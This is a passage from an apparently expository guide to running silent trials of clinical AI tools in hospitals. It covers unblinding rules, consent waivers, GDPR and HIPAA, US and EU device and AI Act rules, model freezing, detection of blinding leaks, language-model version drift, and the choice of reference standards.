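1. **Scope.** The protocol lists the findings that qualify. Each must be able to kill or disable within hours or days and must have a treatment that works better if it starts sooner.
2. **Threshold.** The score must be well above the cut-off the hospital expects to use after go-live. The team sets it on past data so that the reviewer receives a manageable number of cases, perhaps two a day. A case goes to review only after the radiologist has signed the report, and only if the report and the chart show no sign that staff know about the problem.
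3. **Independent check.** A clinician who is neither treating the patient nor analysing the study looks at the scan and the chart within 30 minutes, without seeing the score or any marks the software made.
4. **Call.** If the reviewer sees a problem, the reviewer phones the senior doctor responsible for the patient and describes what is on the scan. The reviewer does not mention the score, and the treating doctor decides what to do.
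5. **Log.** The team records the time of the flag, the reviewer's opinion, the time of the call, the ward's response and the eventual diagnosis. It logs the cases that the reviewer dismissed as well.
6. **Stopping.** A named person outside the study team and the vendor reviews the log every month and can suspend the calls or the whole run.

The reviewer should also receive some scans that the software did not flag, because hiding the score achieves little if every case in the queue was flagged. A research fellow who sees an alarming score should send the case to the reviewer rather than phone the ward directly.

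The rule should work in one direction only. If the clinician suspects a bleed and the software gives a low score, nobody should pass the score on, because seeing a low score from an untested tool could lead the clinician to abandon a correct diagnosis.

A language model has no simple score to set a threshold on, and may produce a page of advice for every patient. The team can instead list a few dangerous situations, such as a prescription for a drug to which the patient has a recorded allergy, and send the reviewer only the cases that match.

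*Sham-controlled trials in cardiovascular medicine* (2026) recommends documenting any unmasking that a patient's care requires, without automatically discarding that patient's later outcomes. The same principle suits a silent trial, where analysts can keep the patient in the study and score the AI's and the staff's answers as they stood before the blind was broken.

The stopping rule has to cover three situations. If the reviewer dismisses 20 flags in a row, the calls are probably not worth the effort. If 15% of the flags were real, a run of 20 false ones would happen only about 4% of the time. If the number of flags suddenly doubles, the software is probably receiving faulty data, and the team should suspend the calls until it knows why. If the reviewer confirms three dangerous misses in a month, the hospital needs to look at its own reporting at once, whatever it later decides about the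 AI. The outside monitor then has to consider whether hiding the output is still defensible. The figures of 20 and three are starting points, and a committee should adjust them to the condition and the number of patients.

Sullivan recommends that trial budgets identify who pays for confirmatory care and that sites document their referral capacity before they enrol anyone. For a silent trial, the budget would need to cover the reviewer's shifts and the repeat scans.

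### What a delayed review can rescue

Many hospitals cannot have a reviewer on call day and night. Some will instead review the flags each morning or once a week, which is enough for some conditions.

| Possible miss | Time in which a call still helps | Slowest useful review |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeding inside the skull | Minutes to hours | Immediate |
| Sepsis | Hours | Immediate, or several times a day |
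| A drug the patient should stop before surgery next week | Days | Daily |
| Suspicious lump on a lung scan | Weeks | Weekly |
| Infant kidney that may need surgery | Usually weeks to months, with repeat scans due anyway | Monthly |

A weekly review cannot help a patient who bled on Sunday and died on Tuesday, although it may show the hospital why the radiologist missed the bleed. A team that chooses weekly review for a fast-moving condition should tell the ethics committee that the review will protect future patients and not current ones, and should decide beforehand how to tell a patient or family about a serious miss that it discovers too late. Batch review does preserve more evidence, because staff will already have made their decisions and much of the outcome will have happened.

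Patients whom neither the clinician nor the software flagged get no second look under any of these schedules.

### Why ethics committees usually waive consent

Most silent trials run without asking each patient for consent. *A Research Ethics Framework for the Clinical Translation of Healthcare Machine Learning* (McCradden, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) is the basis for the three stages that SickKids uses. It gives each stage its own ethical justification and adapts the usual rules of research ethics to it, while keeping protections for individuals. Separating the stages makes sense because each one affects patients differently. Exploratory work mainly puts their privacy at risk, a silent run adds the problem of withheld information, and the tool starts to change their treatment only in the third stage.

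*Extracting Pulmonary Embolism Diagnoses From Radiology Impressions Using GPT-4o* gives the usual grounds for waiving consent. It studied a language model that Virtua Health, a US health system, used to find lung clots in radiology reports. The ethics board waived written consent because the research involved no more than minimal risk, could not practically be done without the waiver and would not harm patients' rights or welfare. It also required that patients receive further information where appropriate.

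The main argument that seeking consent is impractical in a silent trial is that the trial needs to include consecutive patients. People who are unconscious, confused or unable to speak the local language often cannot consent, and a tool may perform worst on these patients. *Waiver of informed consent in clinical research* describes MyTEMP, a Canadian trial that compared two temperatures of dialysis fluid in 15,413 patients at 84 centres. The researchers obtained a waiver because both temperatures were low-risk and because asking individuals would have severely biased the results. Unlike MyTEMP, a silent run does not change patients' treatment.

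Some common grounds for waiving consent do not apply to silent trials. *Large Language Models for Clinical Data Extraction in Workplace Injury Rehabilitation*, a Canadian protocol for a study of records from 2018 to 2024, bases its waiver request partly on many of the workers no longer being in contact with the hospital. Patients in a silent trial are on site, so the team has to show that asking them for consent would distort the sample or overwhelm the staff.

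The waiver also depends on the risk being minimal. A silent run leaves patients no worse off than ordinary care, since without the study nobody would have had the score. But the hospital now holds information that it could have used. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI for sepsis, notes that silent deployment complicates both consent and equipoise, the uncertainty about which option is better that justifies assigning patients to one or the other. The difficulty is greatest in a study with a hidden-output arm, because other patients' clinicians see the same kind of alert. An unblinding rule makes the claim of minimal risk much easier to defend, and a committee has good reason to ask for one before it grants the waiver.

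Other objections do not concern physical harm. The Hastings Center, writing about software that screens health records for suicide risk, notes that patients may feel uncomfortable if nobody told them about an evaluation unrelated to their visit. The NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *Ethics Core Members Pen Guest Editorial for AJOB Focus on Machine Learning* (2022) reports that some commentators on the 2022 framework thought current ethical and regulatory solutions insufficient to protect communities at higher risk of biased models.

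That criticism applies particularly to silent trials, because a waiver takes away each person's chance to refuse. A small silent run may be unable to detect bias, although researchers often answer the criticism by saying that the run will do so. SickKids found sensitivity above 90% in every subgroup where it could be calculated, but the analysis included only six obstructed kidneys from girls and none from one postal area. The team should therefore consult the communities concerned before the run starts, as well as checking the numbers afterwards. The University of Adelaide describes one such arrangement, in which CANAIRI works with the Aboriginal Health Unit of a local hospital network.

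### What to tell patients and staff

Even when consent is waived, a hospital still has to decide whether to tell patients about the study. O'Rourke, Ali and colleagues (2025) treat informing patients and obtaining their consent as separate questions in *Disentangling informing participants from obtaining their consent*. A hospital can put a notice on its website and in its admission leaflets without asking patients for consent. The notice should state the tool's purpose, say that staff will not use its output to guide care, explain who receives the data and how to object, and mention that a doctor may get in touch if a check finds something urgent. It must not give the impression that a computer is watching over every patient, since some patients might then delay seeking help.

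Opinion is divided on how much to tell patients. In *Radiology artificial intelligence for prioritized imaging and diagnosis of lung cancer*, an interview study in Northern Ireland, participants had mixed feelings about explicit consent for AI. Some suggested that patients may not need to know about a tool after the initial testing, which still leaves a reason to inform them during a silent trial. In *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, Hatherley (2024) rejects a general duty on clinicians to tell patients that they use machine learning, and warns that compulsory disclosure might help those responsible for a badly used system to avoid accountability. That argument concerns tools that clinicians use in care. Clinicians do not use the tool in a silent trial, and a notice from the hospital does not shift blame onto the patient.

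Consent is needed again when the study asks something of patients, such as an extra scan or a recording of their consultation. Seeking it is also often feasible. *Informed Consent Disclosures and Minimum Requirements in AI Clinical Trials* analysed 114 AI trials with available consent documents and rated 62 low-risk, so low risk alone is a poor reason not to seek consent.

Clinicians need more information than patients do in a paired reading, because the study measures the clinicians' accuracy. They should know what the team records, who can see individual results, and that managers will not use those results in appraisals. The team should also tell them at the start that urgent errors must still go through the hospital's normal safety process. Staff in a small department can easily identify one another from a table of results, so the team should publish only group figures.

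Staff must also understand that a lack of phone calls does not mean their reports were correct. Most flags never reach the reviewer who calls about dangerous misses, and the software may miss the same bleed as the radiologist. Otherwise, a radiologist who knows about the calls may assume on a quiet night that the software agreed with every report.

### Data protection

*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (Longo, Merone and colleagues, 2026) advises teams to remove identifying details as soon as data enter the research system. A silent trial can only do this in part, because the team has to link each prediction to a later diagnosis and the reviewer has to know which ward to phone. The practical solution is to replace names with codes and give the key to a small group in the hospital who do not analyse the results. These coded data remain personal data under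 the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

A hospital with a waiver of research consent still needs a legal basis for processing data. Under the GDPR, it needs a lawful basis for using personal data and a separate ground for using health data, such as the provision of care or scientific research with safeguards. It will usually also need a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to the people whose data it uses. In the United States, the privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) allows hospitals to use records for quality assessment without patients' authorisation, but use for research requires an authorisation, a waiver or another specific exception.

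The contract with the vendor matters as much as the legal basis. It should forbid the vendor to train models on the data, set a deletion date, and specify where the data will go. SickKids avoided most of these problems by running its model on a local computer that sent nothing over the internet. Longo and colleagues also recommend encryption, role-based access, and tamper-evident audit logs. In a silent trial, these logs also show whether anyone on the care team opened the predictions.

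### Research or quality improvement

The Common Rule, the US federal regulation on research with human subjects, defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A hospital that tests a purchased tool only to decide whether to switch it on may be doing quality improvement, which falls outside the rule. Planning to publish the results does not by itself make the project research, but planning to find out how such tools perform across hospitals probably does.

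The same project can fall partly into each category. The University of Wisconsin's health system silently tested an opioid-misuse screener as part of a quality improvement initiative. *Deployment of Real-time Natural Language Processing and Deep Learning Clinical Decision Support* reports that the system's ethics board still reviewed the study, exempted it as secondary research on existing records, and agreed that it met the requirements for a waiver of consent.

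A team that wants an unblinding rule should be careful with that exemption. One version applies when investigators record the data in a form that does not identify patients, and it forbids them to contact patients or work out who they are, so a study approved on those terms cannot warn anyone. The team should describe the unblinding procedure in its application and ask for a form of approval that permits it.

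The PEACH study in Singapore, in which staff consulted a chatbot after finalising their decisions, went ahead as quality assessment. In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice With Decubitus Risk Prediction Alerts*, Spoon, de Vroed and colleagues (2026) studied a model that predicts pressure ulcers (bedsores) on three wards of Erasmus MC in Rotterdam. The ethics committee ruled that the Dutch Medical Research Involving Human Subjects Act did not apply and that consent was unnecessary. The Rotterdam study was not silent, because nurses saw the predictions every day and wrote care plans for 101 of the 128 admissions that the model flagged.

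The two studies avoided full research review by different routes. Whether a project counts as quality assessment depends on its purpose. The Dutch act applies when medical research subjects people to procedures or imposes rules of behaviour on them, so it depends mainly on what happens to participants. A silent run that took an extra blood sample could therefore fall under the act even if the research was meant to help only one hospital. In the United States, a project like the one in Rotterdam might count as research because of its wider aims, although it required almost nothing of patients. A team therefore cannot simply cite a foreign ruling on a similar tool.

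British teams can classify a study with the Health Research Authority's online decision tool. *Adoption, usability and perceived clinical value of a UK AI clinical reference* (2025) used it to classify a study of the iatroX reference platform as service evaluation, which needed no ethics committee review. That study surveyed users and collected no clinical data, and its author founded the company behind iatroX, so it is a weak precedent for a hospital that intends to run software on thousands of patient records. The team should get its classification in writing from someone independent before the software makes its first prediction.

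Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2025), in *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?*, propose matching oversight to risk, with research ethics approval and stronger evidence for riskier tools. They calculate both risk and expected benefit by multiplying probability, magnitude and uncertainty. Taken literally, this formula gives an untested tool a higher expected benefit the less confidence there is in it. A committee can match oversight to risk without using the formula.

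### Device rules in the United States

Ethics review and device regulation are separate, and a silent trial can need one without the other. Under US law, certain decision-support programs that let a clinician independently review the basis for a recommendation are not medical devices, but this exclusion does not cover software that analyses medical images. If the tool is a device, the study may need an investigational device exemption (IDE), the FDA's permission to test a device that it has not cleared for that use.

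A cleared device that the hospital uses for its cleared purpose generally needs no IDE. An uncleared diagnostic tool can also be exempt if the testing is non-invasive, requires no risky invasive sampling and introduces no energy into the patient. Staff must also confirm any result by another, medically established method before using it for diagnosis. A fully silent run meets this last condition because nobody uses the result. An unblinding rule that sends raw scores to the ward could violate it, which is another reason for the independent check.

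If no exemption applies, the sponsor decides whether the study poses a significant risk, and the ethics board reviews that judgement. Significant-risk studies need the FDA's approval, while others follow shorter requirements. A study exempt from the IDE rules must still meet the FDA's separate requirements for ethics review and consent, where those apply. Since January 2024, the FDA's rules have allowed ethics boards to waive consent for minimal-risk investigations.

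### Clinical investigations and real-world testing in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation defines a clinical investigation as a systematic investigation involving human subjects that assesses a device's safety or performance. That could cover a silent trial, but it is debatable whether patients are subjects of a study that only processes their routine scans. If the trial does count as a clinical investigation, the requirements are most extensive when it is meant to support a product's CE mark (the sign that it meets EU requirements). They are lighter for a product that already has the mark and is used for its intended purpose, unless the study adds invasive or burdensome procedures. National law governs much of the rest, so the team should ask its national authority early.

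Software that analyses tissue slides usually falls under a separate regulation on in vitro diagnostics. The studies subject to its strictest rules include those whose results may influence a patient's treatment. A silent run normally avoids that category, but a rule for disclosing the software's findings could bring it in. The application should therefore state that the ward will receive only a pathologist's own reading of the slide.

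The EU's AI Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 sets the conditions for such testing outside official test environments, including a plan approved by the authorities, registration, a limit of six months with one possible extension, and the informed consent of the subjects. There is no general waiver for hospitals. In its original form, the article covered the Act's own list of high-risk uses, which includes emergency patient triage, and left most medical devices to device law. A developer that wants to test a new triage tool silently in an emergency department could therefore need consent that an ethics committee would otherwise have waived. Article 60 does not apply to a hospital silently running a product already lawfully on the market, because the article covers only an earlier stage.

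Allen and colleagues wrote that the Act would take effect on August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The postponement does not affect device law, the GDPR or national ethics review, so it gives the organisers of a silent trial little relief. The European Commission's original proposal for the amendment, from November 2025, would also have opened Article 60 to AI in medical devices, giving manufacturers another legal route to live testing, subject to the consent requirement. A team that hopes to use this route should check the adopted wording of Article 60, which may differ from the proposal.

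## Building the parallel run and keeping staff blinded

Once a study has its approvals, engineers connect the tool to the hospital's live systems and make sure that nobody on the ward sees its output. If the inputs differ from those the tool will receive after go-live, the run doesn't test the tool as it will be used, and if clinicians see the scores, their decisions are no longer unaided.

### Freezing the tool

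Before the first patient, the team freezes everything that affects the output, meaning the model, the cut-off and the preprocessing. Preprocessing turns raw data into the model's input by, for example, cropping an image or converting units. It is easy to overlook because it often sits in a separate script. At SickKids, Kwong and colleagues traced most of the kidney model's failure on live patients to a change in the images' file format.

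To show later that nothing changed, the team can record a hash of each file, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents that changes if even one character does. *PROMPT* (2026), a study of how parts of a prompt affect a language model on tasks such as reading eye charts, hashed its prompt files and fixed its hypotheses and decision rules before the main tests. A hospital can hash the model file, the preprocessing code and the settings, and have the software record the hashes with every prediction. It cannot do this for a tool that runs on a vendor's servers, so the contract should forbid updates during the run and require a version number with every result.

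The cut-off should come from earlier patients' data. Campanella, Kumar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* for EAGLE, which predicts EGFR mutations from lung tumour slides. Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York normally runs a rapid genetic test on every such tumour, which uses up scarce tissue. The team wanted to skip the test when EAGLE's score was very low or very high. They chose three pairs of cut-offs using slides from before the run, then applied them unchanged to 197 new samples between May and August 2024. The most cautious pair saved 18% of the rapid tests, less than the 25% expected, while the least cautious saved 43%, as expected. Because the team had fixed the cut-offs beforehand, they could not adjust them to hide the shortfall.

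McCradden and colleagues treat the silent period as a time to choose thresholds. A team can do this and still test a frozen threshold if it sets the threshold in the first weeks and counts only later patients in the main result.

### Choosing what triggers a prediction

The Stanford framework *DEPLOYR* offers two kinds of trigger. An event-based trigger fires when a clinician does something in the record, such as signing an order or admitting a patient. The record sends the patient's identifier to the model's server, which fetches the patient's data and computes a prediction. A time-based trigger fires at a fixed interval, such as every 15 minutes. Since no clinician's action identifies a patient, the software first has to query the record for a list of patients on the unit. A time-based trigger suits a sepsis monitoring tool, because patients can deteriorate when no one is placing an order.

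The Stanford team silently ran 12 models designed to reduce wasteful blood testing by predicting whether a test would come back abnormal. Each model ran when a clinician signed the order, the last moment when a prediction could have prevented the test. Cloud computing for the five-week run cost less than $300, but the hospital also needed engineers, data scientists, specialists in the record system and network security staff.

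The trigger also determines which patients enter the study. Doctors often order a lactate test when they suspect sepsis, so if a sepsis model runs only after that order, the study will include few patients whose sepsis nobody suspected, and those are the patients the tool is supposed to find.

The choice of trigger also affects claims about speed. EAGLE ran when the molecular laboratory registered a sample, and its result was ready a median of 44 minutes later, compared with about 49 hours for the rapid test. But the hospital had usually scanned the slides several days earlier. Campanella and colleagues point out that an earlier trigger, such as a clinician's order for the AI result, would have produced the answer sooner.

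### Using the data as they stood at that moment

Many hospitals keep patient data in a live database, which staff use, and in a research warehouse, which receives a tidied copy later. Developers usually train models on the warehouse copy. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2021), Ötles, Oh and colleagues found that data at the University of Michigan typically took a day to a week to reach the warehouse, so they built a separate feed with a delay of less than eight hours.

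The warehouse also has the timing problem described earlier for old records, because staff may enter a blood pressure hours after measuring it and backdate the entry. The codes that mark a patient as an inpatient may also change during a stay, so the Michigan team identified patients from the live hospital census instead.

The team then measured how much the data feed mattered. Its model predicted which inpatients would develop *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that patients often catch in hospital. The model ran silently on 26,864 admissions over a year, with an AUROC of 0.767. Afterwards the researchers extracted the same patients' data from the warehouse, ran the model again and got 0.783. On the previous year's warehouse data, the figure was 0.778. They could therefore split the total loss into a part due to the passing of time and a part due to the data feed:

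total loss = (old year, warehouse − new year, warehouse) + (new year, warehouse − new year, live)

0.778 − 0.767 = (0.778 − 0.783) + (0.783 − 0.767)

0.011 = −0.005 + 0.016

The data feed, not the change of year, accounted for the whole loss in ranking. These differences are small enough that they could be due to chance, but any team can repeat the calculation at the end of its own run. Finding the faulty input also helps. Of the model's 8,070 inputs, 77% differed at least once between the live feed and the warehouse, and 20% differed on more than 1% of patient-days. The researchers replaced one group of live inputs at a time with the warehouse version. Replacing past medications made the most difference, raising the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787 in the first half of the study.

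A parallel run should save the inputs along with the score. *DEPLOYR* stores each prediction with the patient's identifiers, the time and the input values. For each input, the team should also record when staff took the measurement and when it appeared in the record.

Some inputs will be missing. The Stanford models performed better for patients with more data, and the researchers suggest withholding a prediction when too little is available. A team that adopts this rule should log every withheld prediction, because otherwise the tool's accuracy will appear to apply to all patients rather than only those with enough data.

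### Running, storing and logging

Campanella and colleagues built STEP, their software for silent trials in pathology, to handle the routine work at any hospital. They have used it to run EAGLE at Mount Sinai in New York, Memorial Sloan Kettering and the Technical University of Munich. The shared software manages the trial, and each hospital writes small connectors, which the developers call adapters, to its own laboratory system and computers. STEP repeats a cycle:

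1. **Scan.** At set intervals, it searches the hospital's data source for eligible cases from a recent period.
2. **Submit.** For each new slide, it writes a file with the details and sends a job to the computer that runs the model.
3. **Ingest.** It collects the finished results and attaches them to the record of the run. Later information, such as a genetic test result, can be added by the same route.

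The search periods overlap so that a slide that reaches the system late still gets a score. The same slide therefore turns up in several scans, and STEP avoids scoring it twice by giving each job an idempotency key, which the database accepts only once per trial. To form the key, STEP computes a hash from the slide's identifier, its file location, and the model's name and version, then combines the hash with the version and the slide identifier. If a later scan finds the slide again, STEP skips it. A failed run can still go through again because a retry gets its own key.

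Installing a new model version changes every key, so STEP will score the slides again, as it should. But the hash covers the file's location, not the image itself. If a technician rescans a blurred slide and saves it under the same identifier and location, STEP will treat the new scan as already scored. If the archive moves a file, STEP may score it twice. A change in preprocessing won't alter the key unless the team also changes the version number, so the team should update that number every time.

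The results should be stored where care staff cannot open them. At Michigan, the scores went to a secure server that only the researchers used. Hospitals that run the model through the medical record have to close every route by which the record can display a score. *DEPLOYR* can send scores to a column in the patient list, a row in the vital signs chart, a clinician's message inbox, a pop-up alert, or a hidden field that sets off other alerts. Its event-based triggers also depend on the record's alert system, which can both request a score and display it. A single wrong setting could therefore show scores to staff during a silent run.

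The log needs to record failures and delays as well as successful predictions. When a model crashes or returns an invalid result, STEP can record a standard "failed" result, so the slide stays in the study. At Michigan, the pipeline failed on 10 of 356 days because of a fault in the admissions feed that lasted from mid-December into February, and patients got no scores on those days. Tonekaboni, Morgenshtern and colleagues (2022), in *How to validate Machine Learning Models Prior to Deployment*, tested a system that processes signals from intensive-care monitors. Half of the messages took no more than about five seconds, but one in ten took more than a minute, which an average would have hidden.

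The protocol should specify how to count cases where the AI fails to return a result. The Shanghai eye-disease protocol by Peng and colleagues is inconsistent because it excludes program errors but scores a missing diagnosis as wrong. It is better to count every failure as unflagged in the main analysis, since staff would have received no warning, and to report accuracy on completed cases separately.

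Every day, someone should compare the log with a list of eligible patients. If the radiology department performed 62 head scans yesterday and the log contains 57 scores, the team has to account for the other five. Perhaps three came from a portable scanner that labels its images differently, and two jobs crashed. Portable scanners often serve the sickest patients, so losing those three scans could make the tool look better or worse than it is. The list must come from a source that does not depend on the trigger, such as the scanners' own records, because otherwise a patient whom the trigger missed will be absent from both the list and the log. The team should also look for scores with no matching patient, which may come from test records or scans of the wrong body part.

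### Collecting judgements at the bedside

For some conditions, the hospital's records contain no clear outcome to check the model's predictions against. Tonekaboni and colleagues faced this problem with a model that estimates the risk that a child in the SickKids intensive care unit will deteriorate. They had trained it on cardiac arrests, but children deteriorate in many other ways, and staff prevent some of the arrests. Their protocol for a six-month silent trial therefore asks clinicians to judge the risk themselves.

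The evaluators are medical trainees who work in the unit but are not directly responsible for patients while taking part. A trainee opens a patient's page by scanning a code on one of the 42 beds with a tablet, which requires being at the bedside. The trainee first places the patient in a broad risk category and only then sees the model's estimates over time. Trainees can drag the latest estimate to a level they consider more sensible and type a reason. As in the throat-disease study, comparing the judgements made before and after seeing the model's output shows how far it changes the trainee's mind. With about 200 admissions a month, the trial could collect judgements on up to 1,200 children.

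The design is weak as a blinded study because trainees see the model's output, can read other evaluators' notes about the same patient, and may be treating patients on the unit the following week. A trainee's second judgement of a child is therefore not independent of the model. A team that copies the protocol should compare accuracy using only each evaluator's first judgement of each patient, and should keep evaluators off clinical duty in that unit until the run ends.

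### Who is blinded to what

Calling a study "blinded" does not explain much until the protocol lists each role and what it may see.

| Role | What to hide | What could go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Care staff | Scores, flags, marks on images and any list sorted by score | They change the patient's care or their own recorded judgement |
| Adjudicators, who decide the reference standard | The tool's output, including whether it flagged the patient | They lean towards or against the tool in doubtful cases |
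| People who enter data into the tool | The final diagnosis | They emphasise details that point to it |
| Model operators, who keep the system running | Diagnoses and clinicians' answers until the run ends | They adjust the system until it fits the answers |

Operators usually need to see scores and error messages to notice that a feed has broken, but they do not need to know which patients turned out to be ill. Peng and colleagues hid the AI's output from the expert panel and the panel's diagnoses from the students who typed in patients' histories, but gave the developers access to everything. A developer who knows the right answers and can still edit the prompt may unintentionally fit the tool to the test cases. If developers must investigate an error during the study, they should receive a separate batch of cases that will not count in the results.

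### How blinding leaks, and how to find out

Before the study starts and throughout it, the team should check that the AI's output isn't leaking to staff, because a software upgrade can undo a setting that was correct on the first day.

| Leak | How it happens | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Overlay in the image viewer | The vendor's software sends its marks to the image archive, and the viewer shows them with the scan | Open a flagged test scan from an ordinary radiologist's account on each type of workstation, and again after every upgrade |
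| Re-ordered worklist | Triage software moves flagged scans up the queue | Compare waiting times for scans just above and just below the cut-off |
| Score in the medical record | Someone leaves a display column or an automatic alert switched on | Log in as a nurse and as a doctor and look for the score of a test patient |
| Researcher who also works on the ward | The same person can open the scores and treat the patients | Compare the list of people with access against the duty roster every week |
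| Technical messages | An error email includes the patient's name and score | Make a test job fail and read every message it generates |
| Adjudicators' case files | The file includes the AI's report or a marked image | Have someone outside the panel inspect a sample of files before the panel sees them |

The waiting-time check uses regression discontinuity, a method that *DEPLOYR* recommends for measuring what an alert does after go-live. Patients who score just below a cut-off are nearly identical to those just above it, so if staff see alerts only above the cut-off, any sudden jump in treatment there is probably the alert's effect. In a silent run there should be no jump. If the cut-off is 0.5 and radiologists report scans scoring 0.49 after 40 minutes but scans scoring 0.51 after 20, something is probably acting on the flag. The check needs many patients near the cut-off. It can miss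 a leak that exposes the full score, because staff may then respond more as the score rises, with no jump at the cut-off.

The hardest leaks to prevent come from researchers who also work on the ward, as the clinician who cares most about a project often does. Withdrawing that person's access to individual scores is more reliable than asking them to forget what they saw. They can still receive weekly totals, such as the number of flags and failures. The team should also check the score store's access log for logins from ward computers. The unblinding rule allows confirmed urgent findings to reach the ward, but the analysts need a record of each one.

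Another check is to ask staff what they know. *The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool*, a guide to judging bias in studies of medical language models, recommends verifying that blinding worked, for instance by asking evaluators whether they could identify the AI's answers. When the AI produces flags instead of prose, a correct guess doesn't prove that blinding failed, because doctors will guess that the software flagged the sickest patients and will often be right. It is more useful to ask how they reached the guess. "She looked septic" is harmless, whereas "there was a box on the scan" means that the viewer is showing staff the AI's output.

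### What is different about language models

EAGLE gives the same output each time it processes the same slide, but a language model may answer the same question differently an hour later, and its developer may change it without telling the hospital. Peng and colleagues warned of unannounced changes to ChatGPT, citing a study in which the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 did worse than the March version on some tasks, including writing code.

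A hospital can reduce this risk by requesting a dated version of the model or by running a model on its own computers. For every answer, it should save the version the service reports, the full prompt, any documents the system looked up, and the settings. It should also start a new conversation for each patient so that nothing carries over from the last one.

*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set of test questions whenever the model version, the prompt, the document search method or a large part of the document collection changes. The test checks whether an answer now omits a required fact, or whether the model has started to give advice it used to refuse; the wording need not be identical. Since vendors may not announce a change, a hospital should also run the set every day. Fifty invented patients with known answers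 might be enough to reveal a large shift, though not a subtle one.

A prompt edit takes a minute and often fixes a visible mistake, but it also creates a new version of the tool. This happened when the Singapore team corrected a dangerous answer by adding empagliflozin to the protocol in PEACH's prompt. During a silent run, the study team should record corrections and save them for the next version. If a correction cannot wait, or the vendor withdraws the model halfway through, the team should run the old and new versions on the same patients for a few weeks where possible, and report their results separately.

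The protocol also has to specify which answer counts. The natural choice is the first, because a clinician would have received that one. The team can ask again on a random sample of patients to measure how often the advice changes, but must not pick the best answer or quietly replace a bad one. A safeguard like STEP's idempotency key is more important for a language model than for EAGLE, because asking a chatbot twice may produce two conflicting recommendations for one patient, rather than the duplicate produced by scoring a slide twice. Software should retry automatically only if no reply arrived. An empty or garbled reply should be logged as a failure, because a clinician would have had to deal with it.

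Evaluators may recognise a language model by its sources as well as its style. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) had experts compare pairs of answers from different systems, and based its main analysis on evaluators who saw the text without citations, since a system's choice of sources and citation style could identify it. *Freely accessible large language models for parent education in pediatric immune thrombocytopenia* tested chatbots' advice about a childhood bleeding disorder. The researchers removed the models' names and locked away the key until all the scoring was done, but they used the same letter for the same model on all 40 questions, so a reviewer who recognised model A's style once could identify it every time. Shuffling the letters for each question would easily have prevented that.

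## Establishing what was true for each patient

When the run ends, the study team has the AI's stored answer for each patient and, in a paired study, the clinicians' answer too. The team still has to find out which patients had the condition. The AI can look better or worse than the clinicians on the same answers, depending on which patients the team checks and how.

### Where the truth can come from

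The easiest source to obtain is the diagnosis that clinicians eventually write in the chart. It usually exists because a clinician suspected something and ordered a test, so it leaves out patients whose condition the clinicians missed. *Symptom checkers*, a review of programs that tell the public how urgently to seek help, covered nine studies that used real patients and were not limited to one topic. Seven of them recruited people at healthcare facilities and took the diagnoses from their records. None of the studies investigated all the participants, or even a random subset of those to whom the program had given low priority. Such records could not include anyone who stayed at home because a program had wrongly reassured them.

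Some researchers skip the reference standard. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, which covered 131 studies of eye-imaging AI, found that 29 compared the AI with human performance and used no other reference standard. Those studies could measure only how often the AI and the humans agreed.

A laboratory or tissue result is usually more reliable, particularly when it defines the disease, as a biopsy does for cancer. But hospitals rarely test everyone, and the EGFR study at Memorial Sloan Kettering was an exception. Test results can also be wrong. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) gives the example of researchers who assessed chest CT for Covid-19 against a single swab test, which can be negative early in the infection. The measured specificity of CT was only 25%, probably an underestimate because some of the apparent false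 positives were infected patients whose swabs were falsely negative.

Following patients through a cancer or death registry can reveal cases that everyone missed at the time, as the 39-month follow-up in the London mammography study did. But follow-up takes years, and a tumour diagnosed in the thirtieth month may not have existed on the day of the scan. If follow-up is too short, missed cases stay hidden. Pavlou and colleagues cite a review of MRI for early multiple sclerosis in which studies with shorter follow-up tended to overestimate sensitivity and underestimate specificity. The team should therefore specify the follow-up period in the protocol. Even then, events that treatment prevented will not appear in the follow-up data.

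Most conditions lack an error-free test, according to Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013) in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*. A panel of experts can instead review each patient's history, results and later course, and decide whether the condition was present. This takes a lot of specialists' time, and they often disagree.

A team can combine several imperfect tests if it writes the rule for combining them in advance and excludes the AI's output from that rule. It may also have to use different methods for different patients, since surgeons won't biopsy a breast that looks healthy. Pavlou and colleagues warn that using a better test for the positives than for the negatives makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high.

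### Three answers from the same 10,000 patients

Suppose a hospital silently runs a model on 10,000 patients, and we know which 200 of them have a disease.

| | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by clinicians and model | 90 | 40 |
| Flagged by clinicians only | 30 | 360 |
| Flagged by model only | 50 | 930 |
| Flagged by neither | 30 | 8,470 |

The clinicians found 120 of the 200 patients with the disease, a sensitivity of 60%. The model found 140, or 70%. A real study team cannot see this table and has to estimate these figures from the patients it checks.

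| What the team counts as a case | Cases | Clinicians' sensitivity | Model's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who has the disease | 200 | 60% | 70% |
| Patients diagnosed in usual care | 120 | 100% | 75% |
| Patients flagged by either side, then confirmed | 170 | 71% | 82% |

If the team takes the diagnoses made in usual care as the truth, only the 120 patients whom the clinicians found count as cases, so the clinicians' sensitivity is 100% by definition. The model found 90 of the 120, so its sensitivity is 75%, and the 50 patients whom it alone found count as false alarms. Its PPV appears to be 8% when it is 13%. No tool could beat the clinicians under this rule. Even a perfect model that found all 200 patients would only equal their sensitivity, and would appear to have raised 80 false alarms.

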